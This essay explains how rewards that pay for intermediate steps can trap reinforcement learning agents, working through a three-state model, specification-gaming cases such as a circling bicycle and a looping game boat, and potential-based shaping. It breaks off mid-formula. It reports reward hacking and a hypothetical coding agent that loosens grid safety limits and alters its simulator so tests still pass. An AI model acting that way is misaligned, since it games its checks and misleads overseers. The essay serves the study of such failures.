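# Rewards that treat means as ends: how they arise in real reinforcement learning and when they cause severe misalignment

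## What does it mean for a reward to mix ends with means?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward, based on what happens. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the behaviour that brings the most reward. Engineers have used this method to train programs to play games and control robots, and they now use it to train language models too. In each case, somebody has to decide what earns reward and how much.

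In practice, people often reward steps towards a result as well as the result itself. Some write the reward that way on purpose, while others fit it to human judgements that already have the steps mixed in. Either way, the reward treats a means as an end. It is not obvious how much this matters, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that it can matter enormously. In a small artificial world they constructed, mixing in means even slightly makes the highest-scoring behaviour the worst one possible. Chess examples can introduce most of the vocabulary needed to follow their argument.

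### Reward and value in a game of chess

The *agent* is the program that acts, here the chess player. A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the position on the board and whose turn it is. An *action* is a legal move. After each move the game enters a new state, which the agent can predict only with some probability because it does not know how the opponent will reply. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state, either by picking a single move or by assigning probabilities to several. Together, the states, actions and transition probabilities form a Markov decision process.

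A *reward function* assigns a number to every state. It is easy to write one for chess. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) assigns 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing one and 0 to all the others. He leaves draws aside, but they can also get 0. A function like this, which scores each state by what the player wants for its own sake, is the *true reward*. Few tasks outside games have a true reward that anybody can write down.

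To compare policies one needs a single figure for each. Marklund and colleagues use the *average reward*, which is the reward per step over an endless run:

r(π) = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) × the expected value of [r(S₀) + r(S₁) + … + r(S_T−1)]

Here π is the policy and S₀, S₁ and so on are the states the agent passes through. Suppose the agent plays one game after another, each lasting forty of its moves, and out of ten games it wins six, loses three and draws one. It collects 6 − 3 = 3 points over 400 moves, an average of 0.0075 a move. One policy is better than another if its average is higher, and the optimal policy has the highest average.

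Now the agent captures the opponent's queen. The true reward for that position is 0, the same as for the opening position. Suppose that each side was equally likely to win before the capture, and that the agent wins nine times in ten after it. The agent's expected final score has then risen from 0 to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A state's *value* is the reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards, as opposed to the reward it receives in that state.

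For an agent that never stops playing, the definition needs one adjustment. The total of all future reward would grow without limit from any starting point, so Marklund and colleagues subtract the best achievable average, r\*, from the reward at every step and add up what remains:

V\*(s) = the expected sum of [r(S_t) − r\*] over all future steps, starting from state s and following the optimal policy

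(Strictly, this is the limit of a discounted sum as the discount goes to zero.) The result is positive for states with better prospects than usual and negative for states with worse ones. In the chess example, the capture raises it by about 0.8, plus or minus a small correction for how long the rest of the game lasts.

Value is a forecast of reward, so it depends entirely on reward, but anyone choosing a move looks at value. A teacher who calls a move "good" almost always means that it makes winning more likely, not that it has won the game on the spot. Everyday praise and advice often make value judgements of this kind, which is one reason reward and value are easy to confuse.

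### Ends, means and Alice's vegetables

Winning is the chess player's *terminal goal*, which she wants for its own sake. Capturing her opponent's queen is an *instrumental goal*, which she wants only because it helps her win. Van Roy likewise argues that a player cares about protecting her own queen only so far as it helps her win, so a strong player will sacrifice the piece if doing so forces mate.

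The rules of chess define the end. In other settings, a machine may have to infer the end by watching people, and a single choice can have more than one explanation. Marklund and colleagues imagine a woman called Alice, whose AI assistant learns her preferences from her choices. Offered ice cream or vegetables, Alice chooses the vegetables. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables quite a lot but eat them because she believes they are good for her health.

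Suppose Alice loves vegetables and gives no thought to her health. A plate of them might be worth 4 to her and the ice cream 1, so she picks the vegetables. Now suppose she eats vegetables only for her health. The plate might be worth −1 in itself and the ice cream 3, but the better health that follows from the vegetables is worth another 6. The vegetables then total 5 against the ice cream's 3, so she picks them again, and an observer sees the same choice in both cases.

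Suppose the assistant finds an ice cream as healthy as the vegetables. If Alice loves vegetables, the ice cream is still worth only 1 to her, and the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she cares about her health, it is worth 3 + 6 = 9, far more than the 5 she gets now, and the assistant should bring it to her at once. An assistant that has only learned that vegetables are good will keep serving them in both cases. It credits the vegetables themselves with the value of the health they lead to, so it misses every other way to make Alice healthy, even though it has no false beliefs about nutrition.

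The *proxy reward* is the function that an agent actually learns to maximise, and it stands in for the true reward. Marklund and colleagues use the term *conflation* for a fault in which the proxy mixes reward with value, and they define this mixture exactly in mathematical terms. A chess agent that gets 1 point for winning and half a point for every queen it captures has a conflated proxy in an informal sense.

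### Why anyone would pay for means

Designers have a decent reason to reward means as well as ends. If a beginner is rewarded only for the final result, it receives one number at the end of a forty-move game, with no hint as to which moves earned it. The decisive move may have come thirty moves earlier. A reward for progress along the way, which engineers call *reward shaping*, gives the agent something to learn from much sooner, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that it can speed up learning a good deal. They also point to research on evolved rewards, which offers a similar explanation for animals. An animal rewarded only for reproducing would have very little to learn from, and the desires for food and play seem to be inborn, although they affect genetic fitness only indirectly.

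Textbooks have nonetheless advised against the practice for decades. Marklund and colleagues quote Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998), the standard work in the field, which says that "the reward signal is not the place" to tell the agent what its designer already knows about doing the job. Sutton and Barto worried that an agent rewarded for subgoals might find a way to reach them without ever reaching the real goal. The designer can put knowledge about how to do the job elsewhere, for instance in the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of value. Experience can correct a bad initial estimate but not a bad reward, because the reward is what the agent learns to maximise.

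The half-point bonus for capturing queens shows how such an agent might go wrong. An agent that captures the queen and wins scores 1.5. But a pawn that crosses the board can become a new queen. In a contrived game where the opponent cooperates, the agent could let five pawns through, capture all six queens and then lose, for a score of 6 × 0.5 − 1 = 2. The proxy reward for this game is higher than for the win, even though a loss is the worst possible result under the true reward.

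Sociologists had noticed the same drift in human organisations. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) called it the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". He gave the example of officials who refused citizenship to Bernt Balchen, Admiral Byrd's pilot, because the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his five years' residence in the United States.

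### A means, a measurement or a part

People usually call failures of this sort examples of *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities. It is a useful warning but a thin theory, because optimising a proxy sometimes serves the real goal well. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes recent attempts to state the law formally for machine learning, in order to separate the cases where optimising a proxy helps from those where it does harm.

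One way to make the law less vague is to ask how the proxy is related to the goal. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth mentions familiar proxies such as step counts for health, test scores for education and publication counts for success in research. He groups them because each is a simple stand-in for something complicated, but they differ in a way that is important for understanding conflation.

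Walking is a means to health. It causes some of the thing that people want, so a person who walks more in order to raise her step count will, up to a point, get healthier. She goes wrong when the steps become the point, for example when she paces the hallway at midnight to reach ten thousand and loses the sleep that would have done her more good. (The step counter is a further proxy on top of the walking, and she could fool it by shaking her phone, but that is a different mistake.)

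A test score measures education. Learning raises the score, but a higher score does not by itself produce learning. Teachers who drill last year's questions can raise scores without teaching their pupils much.

A publication count covers only part of what a research department wants, because the department also wants its papers to be original and significant. Neth calls such a measure a "subset proxy", and in his example the department ends up flooding the journals with variations of the same paper.

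He also works through a small example of this, using a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. Only happiness and beauty matter, they count equally, and resources are limited, with each further unit of either taking more resources than the last. The best achievable mixture is about 3.32 of each, or 6.64 in total. An optimiser that maximises only happiness puts all the resources into it and ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than starting with 3 of each (a total of 6) but slightly better than starting with 2 of each (a total of 4). So a proxy can leave out half of what matters and still improve on a poor starting point.

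Of these, only rewarding a means is conflation. A means has value in the technical sense because reaching it makes true reward more likely later. A high score on a bad measurement does not itself lead to true reward, so it has no value to confuse with reward. A part of the goal has true reward of its own, and the proxy is wrong because it omits the rest. Better measurement will not fix conflation, because the agent may be correctly measured as reaching a stage that leads to the goal, and may still collect reward there without going any further.

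Actual cases often involve more than one fault. Van Roy opens his lecture notes with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his daughter. Van Roy uses the story to introduce *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on the proxy reward while doing badly by the true one. The wish seems to have two faults. It makes gold an end, though gold is mostly a means, worth having for what it buys. It also leaves out things the king wanted for their own sake, above all his daughter. Adding her to the wish would correct that omission, but the king would still be treating gold as an end.

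### The hopeful hypothesis

None of this yet shows that rewarding means does serious damage. Marklund and colleagues describe an optimistic view, which they then argue against, that the states people value are mostly stages on a sensible route to the goal. A reward for those states would then encourage the agent to take that route and do the task roughly as a person would. Van Roy restates the idea in his notes, saying that the proxy merely encourages policies its author already thought desirable.

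The view is plausible. In most chess games, taking the queen goes with winning, and an agent with a modest bonus for capturing pieces would probably play like an ordinary club player who likes to be ahead in material. An employer might even prefer a machine that works through recognisable steps to one that reaches the same result in a way nobody can follow. The first mistakes that come to mind are mild. The assistant that keeps cooking vegetables gives Alice worse dinners than she could have had, but she stays healthy. It also seems natural that a small fault in the reward would do only a small amount of harm, since an agent rewarded almost entirely for the end should mostly pursue the end.

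Rewarding an agent for a means does not ensure that it will go on to the end. A person moves on from a milestone because she values it only as a way to the goal, but an agent that earns reward for being at the milestone has a reason to stay there or keep returning. Whether it does so depends on whether staying earns more reward than finishing. That depends on the environment as much as on the reward, because the environment affects how often the agent can collect the reward for the means and how often it can collect the reward for the end. A small reward that the agent can collect at every step may outweigh a large one that it can collect only rarely.

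Marklund and colleagues therefore claim only that the hopeful hypothesis fails in certain environments. Ordinary chess is probably not one of them. An agent given a small bonus for capturing the queen would most likely still play to win, because its opponent rarely has more than one queen to lose.

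## How can a small amount of mixing produce the worst possible behaviour?

Marklund and colleagues constructed an artificial world with only three states, in which an agent can stay at a means indefinitely. It is small enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows how much the result depends on the numbers.

### The definition of conflation

Write r for the true reward, V\* for the value function and r̂ for the proxy reward. By the definition of Marklund and colleagues, r̂ conflates reward and value if

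c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V\*

for some positive number c, some constant k, and some β that is greater than 0 and at most 1. The number β is the *degree of conflation*. With β = 0.1 the proxy is nine parts reward to one part value. With β = 1 it contains no reward at all and pays for each state purely according to its prospects.

The constants c and k let the proxy have a different unit and zero point. Doubling the reward in every state doubles every policy's average, and adding 5 to every state adds 5 to every average, so neither changes which policy is best. Marklund and colleagues also assume that V\* is not r in another unit, because if it were, mixing the two would change nothing. Under this assumption, they prove that a conflated proxy has exactly one degree β.

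### Three states

At each step the agent has two actions, "move" and "stay".

| State | True reward | Effect of "move" | Effect of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | to the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise no change | no change |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | to the terminal goal | no change |
| Terminal goal | M | to the common state | to the common state |

M is large and ε is small, so an agent that tries to leave the common state usually has to wait a long time.

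This world is roughly like the working life of a band. On most days the band looks for a booking, and on one day in fifteen it finds one. It then hires a hall and rehearses, at a cost of 1, and the next day it gives a concert that earns 20. After the concert it looks for bookings again. But the band can also put off the concert and rehearse for another day, or for every day after that.

Marklund and colleagues use these numbers, M = 20 and ε = 1/15, in a diagram of the model. The worked figures here are calculated from their general formulas and are not results reported in the paper.

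An agent that always moves spends on average 15 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 over 17 steps, an average of about 1.12. This is the best possible average, which in general is r\* = ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). An agent that never leaves the common state averages 0. A third agent moves until it reaches the instrumental goal and then stays there, losing 1 at every step. Because the run never ends, its average is −1. That is the lowest reward in the model, so no policy can do worse, and Marklund and colleagues call this outcome *severe misalignment*.

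The states look quite different when compared by value. An agent in the common state waits 15 steps on average, and each step earns 19/17, or about 1.12, less than the best average. Being at the instrumental goal is therefore worth 15 × 19/17, or about 16.8, more than being in the common state. Being at the terminal goal is worth 20 − 19/17, or about 18.9, more than being in the common state, because the agent collects 20 in one step and then returns to the common state. Adding a constant to every value makes no difference, so we can set the three values to 0, 16.8 and 18.9.

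So the instrumental goal has the worst reward of the three states and nearly the best value. A rehearsal costs money, but a band that is rehearsing has a concert the next day. Mixing value into the reward hardly changes what the proxy pays at the terminal goal and changes a great deal what it pays at the instrumental goal:

- common state: 0
- instrumental goal: −1 + 17.8β
- terminal goal: 20 − 1.1β

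### Where the behaviour tips

Suppose an agent at the instrumental goal can either stay there for 17 steps or make one average trip round the circuit, which takes the same time. Both plans include one step at the instrumental goal. For the other 16 steps, staying keeps the agent at the instrumental goal, while the trip puts it in the common state for 15 steps and at the terminal goal for one. The common state gives no reward, so staying gives more total reward whenever the reward per step at the instrumental goal is more than a sixteenth of that at the terminal goal.

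| Degree β | Proxy per step from staying at the instrumental goal | Proxy reward at the terminal goal | Proxy per step from always moving | True average of the winning policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.05 | −0.11 | 19.94 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | −1 |

At β = 0.10 the agent already earns proxy reward for staying at the instrumental goal, but it moves on because the circuit earns more, so the conflation does no harm. At β = 0.15 a step at the terminal goal still earns twelve times as much proxy reward as a step at the instrumental goal, yet the agent never returns to the terminal goal. No intermediate policy is ever the single best one, so behaviour jumps from the best possible to the worst possible at one value of β.

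For general M and ε, staying beats the circuit if

(1 + ε) × r̂(instrumental) > r̂(common) + ε × r̂(terminal)

Setting the common state to zero, the mixture gives −1 + β(M − 2r\*) at the instrumental goal and M − βr\* at the terminal goal. Substituting these and solving for β gives the tipping point:

β = (1 + ε + εM) / ((1 + ε)M − (2 + ε)r\*)

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15 this is 2.4/19.02, or about 0.13. In slides for a talk on the model, Marklund and colleagues draw it for two sizes of M and two of ε. The formula gives a tipping point for each of those cases, and for a more extreme one:

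| M | ε | Best true average | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/5 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1/15 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 1/5 | 2.71 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 1/15 | 1.12 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

When M is large and ε is small, the tipping point is close to ε + 1/M. The proxy needs a weight of about 1/M to offset the true penalty of 1 at the instrumental goal, and a further weight of about ε to outweigh the trips to the terminal goal that the agent gives up. Increasing M, the value of the terminal goal, shrinks only the 1/M term, so with ε fixed at 1/15 the tipping point never falls below about 0.07.

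The word "slight" needs some care here, because reward is an amount per step while value adds up over many steps, so the two are on different scales. In the last row of the table, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1 and a value of about 997. A weight of 0.2 per cent on value adds about 2, which changes the reward there from −1 to about 1. That change is slight when measured by β or against the 1,000 at the terminal goal, but it reverses the sign of the reward at the instrumental goal, which is the state that matters.

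Marklund and colleagues introduce the trap with a simpler proxy, which equals the true reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives M/20. They say the agent then does best to stay there if ε is small and M is large. By the inequality above, staying is better if (1 + ε)M/20 is greater than εM, which means that ε must be below 1/19, whatever the value of M. The paper's diagram has ε = 1/15, which is too large. With M = 20, the agent would average 1 by staying and 21/17, or about 1.24, by going round, so it would behave perfectly. The paper's claim is still correct because it is about small ε, but a reader who applied it to the diagram would get the wrong answer.

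### The theorem and its geometry

The paper's first theorem generalises the example within this one model. It applies to any fixed degree of conflation b greater than zero, however small. If the proxy conflates reward and value to at least degree b for every M and ε, then for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average of −1.

For any degree of mixing we pick, the theorem gives a world in which that degree is ruinous. The choice of world depends on the degree, so some amounts of mixing may not be ruinous in a given world, as the row for β = 0.10 shows.

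The proof adds little to the arithmetic already done. Marklund and colleagues first show that two inequalities are enough to trap the agent: the instrumental goal must give more proxy reward than the common state, and staying at it must beat the circuit. They then work out the differences in value between the states, using the fact that a state's value equals its reward, minus r\*, plus the expected value of the next state. Substituting those differences into the mixture shows that if ε is below b/3 and M is above 9/b², the margin in favour of staying is more than 2Mb²/9 − 2, which is positive. The other inequality follows from this one. The terminal goal has more reward and more value than the common state, so every mixture ranks it higher. If the instrumental goal beats a weighted average of the two, it must therefore beat the common state.

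For b = 0.1, the proof requires ε below 1/30 and M above 900. These bounds are stricter than necessary, because at ε = 1/30 and M = 900 the tipping point is already about 0.036.

The geometry explains why behaviour worsens suddenly rather than gradually. The shares of time a policy spends in each of the three states over a long run correspond to a point in a triangle. Each corner represents spending all the time in one state: the common state at the lower left, the instrumental goal at the lower right and the terminal goal at the top.

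No policy can reach most of this triangle, because none can spend much time at the terminal goal. The reachable points form a much flatter triangle along the bottom. Its two lower corners are the policy that stays in the common state and the policy that stays at the instrumental goal. Its third corner is the policy that always moves, which spends 1/17 of its time at the terminal goal and so lies 1/17 of the way up.

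A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its three shares, so a reward function is an arrow in the picture, and the best policy is the reachable point farthest in the arrow's direction. Some corner is always among the best points. Because M is so large, the true reward points almost straight up, and the upper corner is best. But the edge from this corner down to the instrumental goal is almost level, so tilting the arrow slightly to the right makes the instrumental goal the farthest point. Mixing in value tilts the arrow this way because value points to the right. In the version of the paper for AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, Marklund and colleagues describe the aligned policy as one that spends as much time as it can at the terminal goal and has to spend the rest elsewhere.

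In any world with finitely many states and actions, the region of reachable shares has straight edges and corners. This world is dangerous because the region is so flat and because of which policy is at the other end of the long edge.

### The two conditions

From the example, Marklund and colleagues draw two conditions that they expect to make reinforcement learning sensitive to conflation more widely:

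1. Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
2. Some states offer high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

They offer these as the intuition behind the model. One can test them by changing one part of the model at a time and recalculating.

The trap depends on the terminal goal being hard to get back to. If the agent always leaves the common state at the first attempt, then ε = 1 and the band plays every third day. The formula for the tipping point becomes (M + 2)/(M + 1), which is greater than 1. Since β cannot exceed 1, no degree of conflation traps the agent, whatever M is. Even when the proxy consists purely of value, the agent keeps going round the circuit, though the margin is narrow. With M = 20, it averages 6.67 by moving and 6.33 by staying.

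If the long wait is restored but the agent can no longer stay at the instrumental goal, it can only stay in the common state or complete the circuit. A conflated proxy always gives more reward for completing the circuit. In the band example, the band is still overpaid for rehearsals, but it must give a concert before it can rehearse again.

If rehearsing, the instrumental goal, had a true reward of +1 instead of −1, an agent that stayed there would average 1 per step, compared with a best possible average of 21/17, or about 1.24. The tipping point would fall to about 0.014, so the agent would get stuck far more easily, but it would lose only about 0.24 per step. The reward therefore has to be well below average for getting stuck to do much harm, but not for the agent to get stuck.

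A state where the agent can linger becomes a trap only if it also has high value, so that it looks like progress. The agent can stay in the common state as easily as at the instrumental goal, and the common state has the better true reward. But the common state has the lowest value of the three, so conflation never makes it more attractive than the others.

### What the model assumes

The theorem covers only the three-state world, and its assumptions are fairly strong. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem for future work.

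The first is that performance means average reward over endless time, so any finite period of behaviour has no effect on it. An agent that gave a thousand concerts and then rehearsed forever would still average −1. Real systems usually work on tasks that end, or give less weight to distant rewards, and an agent with a short horizon can behave differently.

The theorem also concerns policies that maximise the proxy exactly. Agents in training often take random actions in order to explore, and here some randomness increases the true reward. If an agent's policy is to stay at the instrumental goal, but a random action makes it leave on one step in twenty, it will spend 20 steps there on average, losing 20 in true reward, and then gain 20 at the terminal goal. Its average true reward is therefore exactly 0. If it leaves on only one step in a hundred, the average is −0.69. The worst case requires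 an agent that has learned to stay at the instrumental goal and does so reliably.

Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of the mixture is likely to be "too restrictive to hold in real settings". In the three-state model, once the unit and the zero point are fixed, a proxy can vary only in how much it rewards the instrumental goal compared with the terminal goal, so almost any excess reward for the means counts as an exact mixture. The proxy that gives M/20 was not built as a mixture, but it has a degree of 0.11 when M = 20 and ε = 1/15. With ten thousand states, the definition would require the proxy to get the reward for every state wrong in just the right proportion, and no real reward will do that. The definition also uses value under the best possible policy, which the person writing the reward seldom knows, so she can reward only what she believes to be promising.

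This objection weakens the definition more than it weakens the worry behind it. To trap the agent in the three-state world, the proxy only has to give enough reward at the instrumental goal, whatever the source of the excess. Marklund and colleagues note that weaker conditions suffice in their model and possibly far beyond it. Looking for an exact β in a real system is therefore probably a waste of time. It is more useful to compare how much proxy reward the agent can collect per step by lingering at a promising stage with how much it can collect by finishing the job and starting again.

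### "Severe" and "catastrophic"

In the three-state model, "severe" means that the true average is the lowest any policy can reach. The agent does worse than one that does nothing, since a band that never takes a booking doesn't pay for any halls. An agent that chose its actions by tossing a coin would also do much better. On average, it would take 33 steps to complete a circuit and earn 18, or about 0.55 a step, which is nearly half the best possible average.

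The loss is modest in absolute terms. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the trapped agent falls short of the best policy by 2.12 per step, and with M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, by 2.00. The gap widens if M grows while ε stays the same, but only because the agent is missing out on more. Compared with doing nothing, it never loses more than one unit per step. One unit could represent a hall fee or a human life, and the model gives no way to tell which.

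In a later paper on larger harms, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) use a different standard. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between two reference points. The higher one is the best result a policy can achieve if it is chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. The lower one is the result when an agent knows its environment thoroughly but maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot of that kind might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

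On this account the danger comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, and it then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A less able agent could not even get its changes accepted. (The case is hypothetical, and the fault in it is a bad measurement, not a means treated as an end.)

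Their main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ D / p

Here p measures how reliably a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the distance between the safety threshold and the second reference point, and it grows with the number of bits needed to single out a safe outcome. Any single safe outcome the designer describes to the agent will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to provide a list of fallbacks roughly 1/p long. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes.

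The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent learns nothing about one outcome from finding that a very similar one is good. This is a strong assumption, because designers who fit rewards to data rely on the agent to generalise. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within known clusters of outcomes but none between them. Marklund and colleagues leave fuller treatments to later work. They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, and for any limit on information, some proxy combined with some restraint on the agent's optimisation beats the first reference point. A weaker optimiser can therefore be useful even with a reward that would make a stronger one dangerous.

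An agent needs hardly any competence to fall into the three-state trap, because it only has to learn that staying earns reward. In both results, random behaviour is safer than optimised behaviour, but neither result supports the other. The earlier theorem concerns one particular fault in the reward in one small world, while the later theorem covers faults of every kind, under conditions that the small world was not designed to meet.

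Marklund and colleagues have also had second thoughts about how to define catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, say that they used the idea of a capable agent with an unrelated goal in an early version of the other paper, and that they now consider it problematic, because it depends on what such an agent would happen to do in a given environment. They replace it with two new reference values. *Baseline value* is what the designer gets if nobody deploys the agent at all. *Orthogonal value* is what the designer gets from a sequence of states that has no connection with human preferences and that a very short computer program can describe, such as one drawn uniformly at random. Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

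V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

In one of their examples, a grid on which people have already moved the state to somewhere they like, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that brought the result down to 3.9 would therefore be catastrophic to degree 0.5. They also discuss the computer game Minecraft, in which players build cities out of blocks. Filling the game world with random blocks would destroy a city, and most players would call that a catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a vase also brings the result below the baseline value, but only by a little.

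In the new paper, Marklund and colleagues argue against using the worst possible result as the yardstick for severe misalignment, because it describes a malicious agent. People who clear a rainforest do terrible harm to the animals in it, but less than if they set out to torture them. Yet the three-state model defines severe misalignment by the worst possible result. An agent with a slightly conflated reward reaches that result without any malice, because the model has so few states that the agent can hardly end up anywhere else.

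The new definition cannot replace the old label in this case. Suppose that without an agent the three-state world stays in the common state, with a reward of 0 at every step. A uniformly random sequence of states would land on the terminal goal a third of the time, so it would average 19/3, or about 6.3 a step, far more than any agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues say their definition is meaningful only if the baseline value is above the orthogonal value, and here it is below. The three-state world contains nothing that people have built up over time, such as a city, so an agent has nothing to undo.

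## Why do some rewards for progress trap an agent while others do not?

In the three-state model, the agent gets stuck standing still because the proxy rewards it at every step for being in a promising state. In the best-known failures of hand-written rewards, the agent instead keeps moving and returns to where it started with more reward than before. Both failures come from a loop that earns proxy reward without completing the task. Researchers published a way to prevent such loops decades ago.

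### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, set a simulated bicycle two problems at once: staying upright and reaching a particular place. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and charged it nothing for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (Marklund and colleagues retell the story with the circles around the goal instead. A circle centred exactly on the goal would have earned nothing, because the distance to the goal would never change.)

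Some invented figures show how the reward encouraged this. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres nearer to the goal and then takes it about 60 metres back. The agent earns 60 points for the approach and loses nothing for the retreat. After 17 laps it has 1,020 points, more than the 1,000 it could earn for progress by riding straight to the goal. If arriving earned another 1,000 points, 34 laps would still earn more.

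If the agent also lost 1 point for every metre it retreated, each lap would earn it 60 − 60 = 0 points.

Whether circling scores best depends on what happens when the bicycle reaches the goal. Riding straight there earns 1 point per metre, while circling earns only about 0.32. If the bicycle went back to the start after every arrival and could set off again, an agent that maximised its average reward would ride to the goal over and over. If arrival ends the run, circling scores higher, because the agent can keep collecting reward until its total exceeds the fixed amount it would get from riding to the goal.

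Discounting also favours the straight ride. Suppose a metre takes one step and the agent discounts reward by 1 per cent per step. Riding straight is then worth about three times as much as circling, even if arrival earns nothing. So the 1998 bicycle agent may have circled because circling was easy to learn, not because it earned the highest score available. Randløv and Alstrøm remarked that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable for a bicycle. An agent that had only just learned to balance would probably ride in circles anyway, and this reward gave it little reason to stop.

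### Three more cases

In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described a boat that did much the same in the computer game Coast Runners. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells the case. The designers wanted the boat to finish a race as quickly as possible, and they rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. *Reward Hacking*, an online overview, puts the boat's score 20 per cent above that of human players, though this figure is second-hand.

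The two conditions from the three-state model fit the boat fairly well. The boat can finish a race only once, so it cannot visit the high-reward state often. The circle lies partway round the course, so the boat is closer to finishing there than at the start, and it can stay there without ever finishing. The blocks mark the route, and the designers used them to measure progress along it. They are not quite a means to winning, since a boat could presumably win without hitting any.

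People often tell a story about soccer-playing programs alongside these two. The programmers wanted goals, but they also rewarded contact with the ball, because possession helps a team score. The players learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as they could. The story comes without figures, so it is weaker evidence than the bicycle, but it matches the three-state model better than the other two do. Goals are rare, and a player with the ball is in a promising position where it can stay indefinitely without scoring.

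The fourth case is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Popov and colleagues reported it in 2017, and Krakovna and colleagues describe what went wrong. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The designers presumably expected that face to be high only when the red block was resting on the blue one. The agent instead turned the red block upside down, which also raised its bottom face.

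As in the other cases, the agent earned reward without finishing the task, but neither condition clearly holds here. Once the arm has stacked the blocks, it can leave them stacked, so the terminal goal is easy to keep. Flipping a block upside down on the table also brings it no closer to being stacked. The fault is a bad measurement, and rewarding only changes in height would not correct it, because the agent would still earn some reward for the flip.

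### Loops

The bicycle does not fit the three-state model neatly. In that model, the agent stays at a state with high value. The bicycle circled its starting point and was, on average, no nearer to the goal than when it set off, so no place on the circle had especially high value. Its reward also depended on movement between places, whereas Marklund and colleagues define conflation for a proxy that gives each state a fixed reward.

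A designer can misuse value in two ways. She can reward its level, so that the agent earns something at every step for being in a good position and can collect reward by waiting there. Or she can reward every rise in value and ignore the falls, so that the agent can collect reward by moving back and forth between worse and better positions.

We can treat staying put as a loop of one step. In a deterministic environment, an agent that maximises its average proxy reward does best by repeating the loop with the highest average per step. It gets stuck when some loop that avoids the terminal goal has a higher average than every loop that passes through the goal. If the run ends at the terminal goal and no reward follows, finishing has a long-run average of zero, so any loop with a positive total beats it. A positive total is therefore a warning sign, and it does the most harm in tasks that end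 at the goal.

### Taking the reward back

Klassen's 2016 lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, on the 1999 paper of the same name, reduces the bicycle example to four positions in a row with the goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for each step, except the last step into the goal, which earns 100. Riding straight there from the far end earns −3 + 100 = 97. To help the agent learn, the designer adds 3 points for each of the three steps in the right direction before the last, so the straight ride now earns 106. But a step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so taking one of each gains 1 point, where it used to lose 2. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, so it has no reason to go on to the goal.

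Now suppose the designer also takes away 3 points for every step back. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 4 = −2 together, the same as under the original reward. The straight ride still earns 106, which is 9 points more than it originally earned. Every other route from the same start to the goal also gains 9 points, however much the bicycle wanders, so the best route does not change.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this idea its standard form in reinforcement learning. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the *potential*, to every state. In Klassen's example the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

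bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

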